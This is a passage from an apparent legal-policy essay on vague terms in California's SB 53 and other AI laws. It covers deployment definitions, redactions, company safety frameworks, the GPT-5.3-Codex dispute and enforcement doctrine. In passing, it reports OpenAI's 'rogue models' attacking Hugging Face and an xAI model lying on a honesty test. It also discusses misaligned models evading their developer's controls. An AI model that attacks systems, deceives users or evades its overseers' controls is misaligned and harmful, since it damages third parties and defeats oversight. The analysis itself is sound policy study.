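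A court that follows SB 53's instruction to read the act liberally would probably reject that claim. The court would have less reason to do so if the preview were free and had 5,000 users. The act doesn't limit the number of testers or the length of a preview, and Alder doesn't have to tell the state about one. By the time anyone objects, Alder may have officially released the model and published its report, just as Meta had moved to a new legal ground by the time the courts ruled.

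A made-up replacement could rely on facts that officials can check:

> Access is not deployment if the developer gives it to no more than 500 people at a time, charges them nothing, and ends it within 90 days. The developer must notify the state before access begins. Access to earlier versions of the same model counts towards the 90 days.

The last sentence is based on the idea of counting replacement engines. The drawback of these limits is that 5,000 testers may find dangers that 500 miss. A developer that can't publish a report early might also use fewer testers. The law could let the state approve larger trials, provided it answers requests within a few days.

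The EU's AI Act instead bases its duties for general-purpose models on whether the provider has placed the model on the market. This means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays and even if the provider calls the release a preview.

The act exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. "Sole" is stricter than California's "primary", since one commercial use should be enough to disqualify a model. However, Yew and colleagues point out that the exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. The same team in an AI company may do both research and product work, and the company might do little to stop research results from "leaking" into products.

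The research exemption has been compared with one in international whaling rules, which let each government issue its own research permits. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under its permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme wasn't for the purposes of scientific research, but only after another country sued.

The AI Act's exemption for open-source models is safer in one respect, because it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Yew and colleagues warn that firms might call a model open while withholding much of what others would need to use it, but a firm can't use that label to escape the duties that matter most. California could similarly exclude from its evaluation exception any model that has crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.

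### Internal use

Using a model inside the company isn't deployment under SB 53, so it doesn't require a transparency report. A large developer must still cover internal use in its framework and in its regular summaries to the state.

A developer could also keep the model on its own servers and sell only what it produces, such as finished software or drug designs, so that no customer ever operates the model. It could fairly compare itself to an accountant who sends a client a report but not the spreadsheet behind it. Yet a model that carries out large projects for thousands of clients could pose much the same dangers as one those clients operate themselves.

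The AI Act's introductory text comes closer to covering this case. It excludes a model that a provider uses only for internal processes, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for other people or the use affects people's rights. A developer that sells a model's work would have trouble claiming that exclusion. California could add that "deploy" includes using a model to provide a product or service to a third party. This would greatly extend the definition, because most companies use their own software somewhere in what they sell. The drafter might therefore limit the addition to work that the model does mainly by itself.

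"Third party" needs a definition too. SB 53 defines "affiliate" but doesn't use the word in its definition of "deploy". A laboratory that gives a model to its parent company's 100,000 employees could argue that they aren't third parties because the whole group is one enterprise. A prosecutor would reply that the parent company is a separate legal person. Adding the phrase "including an affiliate" would settle this.

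The framework must also describe how a large developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally". The number of employees who use the model is a poor measure of how extensive that use is, because a single engineer can run thousands of automated agents. A threshold based on the computing power used to run the model would be harder to dispute.

### New and substantially modified models

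A developer also needs a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing model. This implicitly exempts modified versions whose changes aren't substantial. SB 53 doesn't define "substantially", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer decides when a modification is big enough to require a new report.

This has some advantages over leaving the word undefined. The developer must publish its test in advance and follow it, and people outside the company can criticise it. But the developer will probably prefer a test that few updates meet.

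Suppose Alder promises a new report whenever a version scores more than five points higher than the previous version on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. It releases an update every month, and each scores three points higher than the last. After a year the score has risen by 36 points, and Alder hasn't had to publish anything. If Alder had to compare each version with the last one that had a report, every second update would require a new report, or six in the year. Coal plant owners could have done something similar under the 20% rule by dividing one large rebuild into several projects.

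Alder's test might not settle the question. The statutory duty applies to any "substantially modified version", so the Attorney General could argue that 36 points is substantial whatever Alder's framework provides. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they may have no written test.

A developer can also change what a model does without changing the model, for example by removing a safety filter, connecting the model to laboratory equipment, or letting it reason for longer before it answers. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court blamed the developer of AlienChat, a chatbot application, for obscene output. The court found that parts of the application outside the underlying model had elicited this output. A developer of a frontier model could use this distinction to argue that it had modified only the surrounding system.

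A better definition would cover changes to the model or to its safeguards, tools or reasoning time, if they materially increase the model's dangerous abilities or make it easier to misuse. "Materially" is still vague, so an agency could list changes that always count, such as removing a safeguard mentioned in the last report. The definition should exclude routine security fixes, because a developer that must publish a long report before repairing a fault may not repair it.

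The act also doesn't specify who must have made the modification. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter article written before the bill passed, warns that a developer might have to update its report after an unrelated company alters its model. The developer might not know about the change, especially if anyone can download the model's weights. A natural reading of the final text avoids this, because the duty applies to a developer that deploys the modified version, and the original developer hasn't deployed someone else's version. Still, the article proposes a fix that would remove the doubt, a single sentence stating that changes by unaffiliated companies create no new duties for the original developer.

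That sentence wouldn't create a duty for the company that made the change. Out of Control notes that a large business can license a model and customise it without becoming a frontier developer, depending on how the law counts training compute. In that case, it might be that nobody has to publish a report on the customised version.

### Publicly accessible information

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a model provides if the public can already find it "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. It would be unfair to treat a model as a catastrophic danger for repeating what anyone can read in a library.

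A developer could stretch this exception by finding each step of a weapon recipe in a different scientific paper. The words "substantially similar form" are a good defence against this, because forty papers that an expert would need months to find and combine are not similar in form to one set of instructions that a beginner can follow. A model that answers questions about why an experiment failed also provides help that a published paper can't.

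The exception works less well for information that originally came from a model. If a user posts a model's dangerous answer on a public forum, the forum is a source other than a foundation model, so the developer could argue that the information is now publicly accessible and the risk no longer counts. A drafter could exclude information that became public through a model's output from the exception, but investigators may be unable to trace an anonymous post's source.

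The drafter could also set a date for the comparison. Wider publication doesn't make dangerous information harmless, but a developer shouldn't have to keep treating a fact as special once it appears in ordinary textbooks. Comparing the model's output with what was available when the developer assessed the model would give both sides a fixed date.

### Good-faith statements

The good-faith exception to the act's ban on false or misleading statements is better designed than the others because it also requires the statement to have been reasonable. An executive's sincere belief isn't enough if a sensible person with the same evidence would not have believed the statement.

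The main gap is that this part of the act doesn't require a firm to correct a statement it later learns is false. Suppose that Alder states in January, on good evidence, that its model can't help anyone make a virus. In June its own tests show that the model can. The exception still protects the January statement, because it was reasonable when Alder made it. The exception wouldn't protect the same statement if Alder repeated it in July, so Alder's lawyers may advise it to say nothing.

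This gap would close if the law required developers to correct a published statement within 30 days of learning that it is materially wrong. SB 53 already gives large developers 30 days to publish a changed framework, so the same period should be workable.

### Redactions

A developer publishing a document under SB 53 may remove information if "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must keep the original and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

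Developers have strong reasons for some redactions. A detailed account of how a company protects its model weights would help thieves, and a list of questions that nearly produced a weapon recipe would help terrorists. But Meta relied on the word "necessary", and here too the firm initially decides what it means. A developer could treat a disappointing test result as a trade secret because competitors would like to know it. Readers might see only a note that the company had removed "commercially sensitive evaluation details".

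Two changes would make that harder. The developer could send the state the full text on the day it publishes the redacted one, so that an official could compare them without first suspecting something. Each redaction could also expire after two years unless the developer gave a fresh reason for it. Most renewals would then be for safety reasons, because many AI trade secrets lose their value quickly while instructions for making a weapon stay useful.

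Filing the full text with the state would create a collection of secrets that foreign spies and criminals would want to steal. For the most sensitive material, officials could instead read the original at the developer's offices and record whether they agreed with the redaction. The developer would keep custody of the secret, but officials would also have judged whether secrecy was necessary.

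## Making companies' own safety documents binding

Under SB 53, a developer decides which updates to a model are big enough to need a new report. It sets that threshold in its frontier AI framework, where it also chooses which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and which safeguards each one needs. The act requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them, and the state can fine those that don't.

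New York and Illinois use the same technique, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept a similar duty.

### Why legislators chose this technique

The companies had already written documents of this kind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised to set risk thresholds and to act when a model crossed one, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Those promises had no legal force, but a legislature could make them binding without first working out which tests and safeguards were best.

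The technique also suits a fast-changing technology, because companies can revise a framework in weeks. Gallagher, who wants tougher rules, reports that Dean Ball sees SB 53's lack of prescription as a strength. The technique addresses fair notice too, because a company would struggle to claim that it didn't know about a rule it wrote.

Making a company's safety framework binding moves the ambiguity from the statute to a document that the company drafts, interprets first and can replace. The company can then word its duties narrowly from the start, instead of having to find a narrow reading of words that somebody else chose.

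A company can also change its safety document later. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change, so on a literal reading, a developer could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy, even at the expense of public safety. The group adds that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their remaining commitments.

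### GPT-5.3-Codex and the word "ambiguous"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines levels of dangerous ability and the company's response to each. The entry for High cybersecurity has three parts, shortened here:

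| Column | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks |
| Associated risk | More and larger attacks; also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that gets round OpenAI's own controls |
| Safeguard guidelines | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |

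A misaligned model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. A model has long-range autonomy if it can carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a serious cyberattack.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to require the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI had already called its own wording "ambiguous" in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a spokesperson said the model hadn't demonstrated that autonomy and that OpenAI was "confident" it complied with SB 53.

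The Midas Project's reading assumes that each column serves a separate purpose. The first sets the trigger, the second explains the danger and the third lists what OpenAI must do. OpenAI seems to have read the rest of the entry this way, because it applied the safeguards against misuse because of the High rating. Another table in the framework also supports this reading. Under that table, long-range autonomy together with a High rating in any category calls for a report on misalignment safeguards. If the cybersecurity entry also required autonomy, it would add little to that general rule.

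This reading also assumes that OpenAI used the model internally on a "large scale", which seems likely for a coding tool at a software company. And it assumes that rating a model High as a precaution has the same consequences as proving that it is High. OpenAI hadn't proved that its model was High, but it had results that it couldn't dismiss, and it described the safeguards for High models as a necessary precaution.

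OpenAI's reading assumes that the second column limits the third. The framework's wording gives this some support, since the third column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" and the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize "the associated risk". If the internal danger arises only when a model is autonomous, a model without autonomy has no such danger to minimize. But OpenAI must also assume that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, and that the company could make that finding without a reliable test. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

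The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. It solved none of the challenges in one outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks, but US government testers saw that it was still producing new findings after tens of hours of analysis.

The Midas Project's reading fits the table better, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from when the framework came out in April 2025, before anyone had a stake in the answer, took the framework to mean that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI could have updated its plan before the release.

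OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. On OpenAI's reading of the framework, the lack of a good test for autonomy helped keep the duty from arising at all. But the framework also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment. OpenAI could have accepted the duty and tried to meet it by documenting that the model couldn't act alone, and the lack of a good test would then have counted against the company.

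It probably also determined whether OpenAI had complied. The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact and conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on internal risks.

The note also exposed a gap in SB 53. If the note changed OpenAI's framework, the act required the company to publish the changed framework and a justification, but it required nothing if the note only explained what the framework had always meant. A company can therefore avoid the rules on amendment by calling a change a clarification.

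The Attorney General's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. A court would also have had to decide which document was binding when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, which isn't clear. In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as legally binding, but in May OpenAI published a separate document and named it as its framework under SB 53.

### The promise to halt development

The level above High is "Critical". OpenAI promised in the Preparedness Framework that if a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety advocates argued that the models had reached that level.

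A model is Critical if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought OpenAI's rogue models had met the Critical threshold, but conceded that "all severity levels" left room for dispute because the models might not have exploited flaws of the most severe kind (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*).

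The phrase doesn't address the second test, which is devising and carrying out "novel strategies" for attacks on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. To deny that the models met this test, OpenAI would have had to argue that the strategy wasn't novel, that Hugging Face wasn't hardened, or that the models had been given more than a general goal. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report instead.

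Soon afterwards the company faced the same question about Astra, a then unreleased model that it says had no part in the July attack. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and called Astra the first model the company had designated Critical. That implies a lower rating for the models involved in July, but the announcement doesn't explain why they fell short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

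Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt "further development" depends on how the promise is read. Read literally, the halt ends once the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, so writing them down might be enough. However, another passage requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. "Further development" could also mean all work on the model or only the training that makes it more capable.

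OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the July attack, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating. A strict reader would count the smaller runs as further development. OpenAI could reply that the rating wasn't yet final and that it had already set new security requirements. It also deserves some credit for acting while the rating was only a possibility. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

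The state would have struggled to enforce the promise in any case. By July, OpenAI's declared framework under SB 53 was its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May. It sorts models into three risk tiers, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word, but the framework omits the promise to halt development. OpenAI commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

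A state lawyer could point out that OpenAI describes the two frameworks as "together" setting out its practices, and refers readers of the newer one to an appendix of the older one. That is a weak basis for a penalty, because OpenAI also says the older framework includes practices that go beyond its legal obligations.

### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company had published no risk tiers for any major model released since May, including GPT-5.6 and Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements.

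The Midas Project can rely on two passages in the newer framework. OpenAI promises to "review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a risk. It also promises to document the results of its assessments in the reports that SB 53 requires it to publish. A reader of both passages would expect the reports to include the tiers.

OpenAI can rely on a qualifier in its framework, under which it estimates risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", and it does not promise to publish a tier as such. The framework sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and attaches no particular safeguard to any tier, although Forlini describes it as committing OpenAI to assign a tier in all four categories and to take different measures at each tier.

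The omission matters little for cyberattacks, since readers can tell that a Critical rating corresponds to Tier 3. It matters more for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no rating for that risk as a whole. OpenAI published tests of Astra's alignment, which bear on the same danger, but readers can't convert the results into a tier. The Midas Project therefore has a reasonable case that OpenAI owed the public a clearer assessment of loss of control, but a weaker case that the assessment had to be a tier number.

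After the July attack, California's Attorney General opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena soon afterwards (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state's lawsuit followed in November. No penalty for failing to follow a framework appears to have been announced in any of the three disputes.

### Banks that measured their own risk

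Bank regulators have a longer record of relying on firms' own assessments. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which absorbs losses, and riskier loans require more capital. Under Basel II, an international agreement that Germany applied from 2007, a bank could calculate the capital it needed with a standard formula or, with its supervisor's approval, use its own model to estimate each borrower's chance of default.

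A bank saves money by estimating a lower chance of default. For a typical €100 million company loan, the Basel II formula requires about €9.2 million of capital if the bank estimates the yearly chance of default at 2%, and about €7.4 million if it estimates 1%.

Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested the results in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 working paper later published in the *Journal of Finance*. They used German records of individual loans to compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the standard formula. They could make this comparison because banks moved their loans to the new system in stages.

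The banks' models under-predicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans under the models had lower reported risk than other loans but defaulted more often. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. The rollout wasn't random, so some of the difference may reflect which loans the banks moved to the models first. But that wouldn't easily explain why the banks reported lower risk on these loans while charging higher interest.

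AI developers face a similar temptation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety framework, once committed the company to pause if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said this commitment created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

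Supervision of AI developers is weaker than supervision of the German banks was. Supervisors had approved the banks' models, and the outcomes of thousands of loans a year showed whether the models' predictions were right. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve a developer's framework, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal a developer's error in time.

Bank regulators let banks keep using their own risk models but limited what a bank could gain from them. Under a reform agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk figure can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. An AI law could similarly require a short list of safeguards for every frontier model, whatever rating its developer gives it.

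### Seven drafting choices

A legislature that wants to keep self-written frameworks can limit the author's advantage in several ways. The wording below is made up.

| Choice | Sample wording | Effect on the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required minimum contents | "For each dangerous ability, the framework must state a test, a limit and the safeguards that apply above it" | OpenAI couldn't have relied on autonomy without a test for it | Some abilities have no good test yet |
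| Definitions fixed by statute | "A model is autonomous if it completes any task on the agency's list without human help" | Replaces OpenAI's judgement with a result | The list goes out of date |
| Notice before amendment | "For 30 days after publishing a change, the developer must comply with both the old text and the new one" | OpenAI couldn't have narrowed the duty on release day by amending it | Delays sensible corrections |
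| No retroactive clarification | "An explanation of the framework applies only to models released at least 30 days after its publication" | The note wouldn't have covered this model | Developers may explain less |
| Doubt read against the author | "If a passage has two reasonable readings, the safer one applies" | The Midas Project's reading would have won | Longer, more defensive documents |
| Outside audit | "The auditor must report how it read any disputed passage" | Somebody other than OpenAI would have interpreted the clause | Fees, and possibly a verdict after release |
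| Liability for misleading statements | "A developer must not mislead the public about its compliance" | Little, if OpenAI's reading was reasonable | Developers may say less |

SB 53 includes some of the items on this list. It specifies which topics a framework must cover but not what the developer must promise about them, and it defines catastrophic risk but not the AI capabilities that lead to it.

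The law needs to delay both amendments and clarifications, because if it delays only one, companies will use the other to make their changes. If the old and new texts both apply for 30 days, no one has to decide whether a change weakens the framework, which can be hard to judge when a company replaces one set of tests with another. A new safeguard could still take effect at once. The law would need an exception, perhaps requiring the agency's consent, for the rare case in which a developer can't obey both versions.

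Interpreting unclear wording against its author is fairer for companies' safety documents than in most of the law. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer, because the insurer chose the words and the customer couldn't change them. A developer is in the same position as the insurer when it writes its own safety document. SB 53 doesn't clearly establish this rule, since its instruction to courts to interpret liberally applies to the act, not to the company's document. If the rule applied only where both readings were reasonable, a developer could protect itself by writing more clearly.

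An audit helps only if the framework contains specific commitments to check. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, but Gallagher warns that a company with a thin framework would probably pass. The auditor might correctly confirm that the company had followed its process of deciding case by case.

SB 53 bans large developers from misleading the public about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so it can apply to voluntary promises. It exempts statements made in good faith, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exemption. A developer that honestly misreads its framework could therefore be penalized for breaching it but not for saying it had complied. The state can also use general consumer law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face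 hack*, reports that the November lawsuit alleges OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

Every specific promise in a binding framework is something the state can penalize, and a vague one is much safer to make. Strict enforcement might therefore leave the public with weaker promises than it had when they were voluntary. The revisions of 2025 and 2026 give this objection some support:

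| Revision | What changed | Connection with the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk; set conditions for lowering safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Came before SB 53 passed |
| Anthropic, shortly before January 2026 | Published a separate, thinner framework for SB 53 | Written for the law |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy | Anthropic's chief scientist pointed to competition |
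| OpenAI, May 2026 | Published a legal framework with no promise to halt, but with new categories for loss of control and manipulation | Written for the law |

The account of Anthropic's changes comes from Gallagher, and the Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments", while praising the company's framework as comparatively detailed.

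Competition explains at least some of this, because companies weakened voluntary promises that no state could enforce. The two documents written for the law are better evidence for the objection, because Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the state a less demanding policy than the one it kept outside the law. Nobody appears to have paid a penalty yet, so at most the two companies were responding to the prospect of enforcement.

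Voluntary promises have not been reliable either. In August 2025 xAI committed in its framework not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Outsiders could at least see the problem, because xAI had committed to a number.

Google's promise was harder to check. It had committed to run new evaluations when an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3 Deep Think. The updated model scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations applied, then added that it had run more safety evaluations.

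Setting minimum contents by law is the most direct answer to the objection, because a company then can't leave them out. OpenAI's newer framework is a small test of this. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess risks including loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Preparedness Framework tracks neither as a separate category. The newer framework includes both, but covers them unevenly. Loss of control gets three tiers, most of them provisional, while manipulation gets a paragraph explaining that the company's approach is still exploratory.

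A legislature could also require a developer to list every public safety promise that it has left out of its binding framework, with a reason for each. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to explain in May why its binding framework left out its promise to halt development. A company could avoid this by withdrawing the voluntary promise, but it would have to do so in public.

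## Deciding who settles doubt and who bears its cost

Better definitions reduce disputes about a duty but don't end them. The Midas Project and OpenAI each had an arguable reading of the clause about GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court or agency is known to have chosen between them. In the meantime, OpenAI acted on its own reading. A drafter can specify who settles such a dispute and what the company must do until then.

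### Courts and agencies

For forty years, American federal courts often let government agencies interpret unclear statutes. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts accepted any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court abandoned this approach in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The dispute concerned a federal law that let the government place observers on fishing boats but didn't specify whether herring boats had to pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. The agency took this omission as permission to charge the boats. The Court held that judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves, and it sent the case back without deciding who should pay.

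Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has relevant expertise and has held the view consistently. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. A federal frontier AI statute that left "material" undefined would leave judges to decide what the word means. If the statute told an agency to define it, judges would mainly check that the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

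Ending deference doesn't always help regulated companies. In *Chevron* itself, industry supported the agency's reading and an environmental group opposed it.

*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it doesn't govern how state courts read state AI laws. California's Supreme Court explained its approach in *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998). If the legislature has given an agency power to make rules, a court checks only whether a rule falls within that power and is reasonably necessary. If the agency is only giving its opinion of what a statute means, the court decides the meaning for itself, but gives the opinion more weight if the agency considered the question carefully and has kept the same position. SB 53 gives no agency a general power to make rules, so courts will treat the Attorney General's reading of most of the act only as an opinion, and one that comes from a party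 to the lawsuit.

New York's courts tend to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute when it depends on technical knowledge, but not when it depends only on reading the words. The state's highest court drew this distinction in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980). A court would probably give New York's new AI office some latitude in deciding whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", because that is partly a technical question. Judges would probably decide for themselves whether one late report counts as several violations, since the answer depends only on the statute's wording.

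The EU's Court of Justice reads a law's wording together with its context and purpose. EU laws exist in 24 equally official languages, so the exact words of one version seldom settle a case. In *Sturgeon v Condor* (2009), the regulation at issue gave passengers a fixed payment for a cancelled flight, but mainly meals, a hotel room and similar help for a delayed one. The court held that passengers who arrive at least three hours late suffer much the same loss as passengers on cancelled flights, so they can normally claim the payment too. Airlines objected that this contradicted the text and made the law unpredictable, but the court confirmed its ruling in 2012.

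When courts read laws this way, companies take a greater risk by relying on a narrow reading, as the carmakers with "thermal windows" found. But honest companies also find it harder to learn their duties from the text. SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally encourages California's courts to take the same approach, though it helps only where the words can have the wider meaning.

### Losing the argument but escaping the penalty

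An agency can be right about what a rule means and still be unable to punish a company for breaking it. General Electric cleaned old electrical transformers with a solvent, which picked up toxic PCBs. The company then distilled the solvent to reuse most of it and burn less. EPA read its rules as forbidding this and fined General Electric $25,000. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted EPA's reading but cancelled the fine because a careful company couldn't have worked out that reading from the rules. EPA's own regional offices had disagreed about it.

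The court was applying the fair notice principle, which leaves the rule in place for the future. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, by contrast, a court can strike down the provision. Courts rarely do this to civil rules on business. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that companies can look up the law before they act, and may be able to ask the authorities what it means. Courts are stricter about vagueness in laws that affect speech.

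Under the rule of lenity, if a law that punishes people still has two plausible meanings after a court has tried its other methods of interpretation, the defendant gets the milder one. In *Bittner v. United States* (2023), a man had filed five yearly reports late, which together should have listed 272 foreign bank accounts. The maximum penalty was $10,000 per violation. The government treated each account as a violation and demanded $2.72 million, but the Supreme Court treated each report as one and reduced this to $50,000. Justice Gorsuch relied partly on lenity, but only one other justice joined that part of the opinion, so it isn't clear how far the rule extends to civil penalties.

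The state AI laws also set penalties "per violation" without defining how to count violations, so a developer could make Bittner's argument. SB 53's liberal-construction clause would weaken an appeal to lenity, but it can't remove the constitutional right to fair notice. In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model only if the provider broke the AI Act intentionally or negligently, so a provider that made a reasonable mistake might avoid a fine.

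Officials' public statements matter too. Because California has accepted that OpenAI didn't have to report the attack on Hugging Face, another developer could reasonably treat a similar incident the same way. If the Attorney General later persuaded a court that such incidents must be reported, the ruling might govern future incidents without letting the state fine developers for failing to report earlier ones.

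If these protections mean that the first company to try a new reading is never penalized, every company has a reason to be first. American tax law reduces this problem by rewarding disclosure. A company that substantially understates its tax normally pays a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Outside tax shelters, it can avoid the penalty if it disclosed the doubtful position on its tax return and had a reasonable basis for it. Large corporations that set money aside in their audited accounts for a doubtful position must also report that position to the tax authority, so they can't warn investors about it without telling the government.

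An AI law could borrow the idea. This version is made up:

> A developer that relies on a doubtful reading of this act may file the reading with the agency. If the reading was reasonable, the developer owes no penalty for following it until 30 days after the agency rejects it. In an emergency the agency may shorten that period.

This clause would not protect a developer that keeps its interpretation in a confidential memo. The agency would also learn which words are hard to interpret. But it would need lawyers to read the filings, because a filing protects the developer indefinitely if the agency doesn't answer it.

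### Rules, guidance, rulings and safe harbours

Officials can also settle doubt before anyone acts on it. Binding rules settle it most firmly, but an agency usually has to publish a draft and answer comments first. Guidance is quicker, since the agency only explains how it reads the law, but a court may disagree. In an advance ruling, an agency answers one company's question about something the company plans to do. A safe harbour lists steps that count as compliance for any company that takes them.

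| Tool | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binding rules | No general power; the emergency office can recognise equivalent federal rules on incident reports | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission, within limits set by the act |
| Guidance | The Attorney General or the emergency office can publish views | The new office | The Commission, which published guidelines in July 2025 |
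| Advance rulings | No procedure for developers | The office could probably create one by rule | No binding procedure |
| Safe harbour | Following a federal reporting rule that the emergency office has recognised | The office could probably create one by rule | Partial: the Code of Practice is a recognised way to show compliance |

Illinois divides the work much as California does, between an Attorney General who enforces the act and an emergency agency that receives reports.

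California's 2018 privacy law offered something like advance rulings by letting any business ask the Attorney General for an opinion on how to comply. Xavier Becerra, then Attorney General, objected that his office would be giving companies legal advice at public expense and might later have to prosecute the companies it had advised. Voters replaced the provision through a 2020 ballot measure. An office advising only a few frontier AI developers would have much less work, but the conflict between advising and prosecuting would remain unless different officials did each.

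Another California law, AB 2013, shows what can happen without guidance. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that the statute doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, and that by January the Attorney General had issued no guidance. OpenAI and Anthropic posted general descriptions. xAI posted a limited one and sued, arguing among other things that full compliance would expose its trade secrets. Sokhansanj adds that xAI's trade-secret claim would be much weaker if the state accepted summaries like OpenAI's. Early guidance accepting such summaries might therefore have protected the law as well as the companies. But the state would have given up any chance of demanding more detail, which may be why an enforcement office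 would hesitate to issue it.

Safe harbours need supervision. An American children's privacy law lets companies comply by joining an approved industry programme. In 2021, one programme lost its place on the approved list after federal staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Companies may also do no more than a safe harbour requires. The EU partly avoids this danger because signing its Code of Practice doesn't guarantee that a company has complied. The Commission may take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

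### "No data, no market"

When nobody has the facts to settle a doubt, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. If the evidence about a model's safeguards is evenly balanced, the developer wins an ordinary American civil case, because the state must show that its claim is more likely true than not. The developer would lose on the same evidence if it had to prove that the safeguards were adequate.

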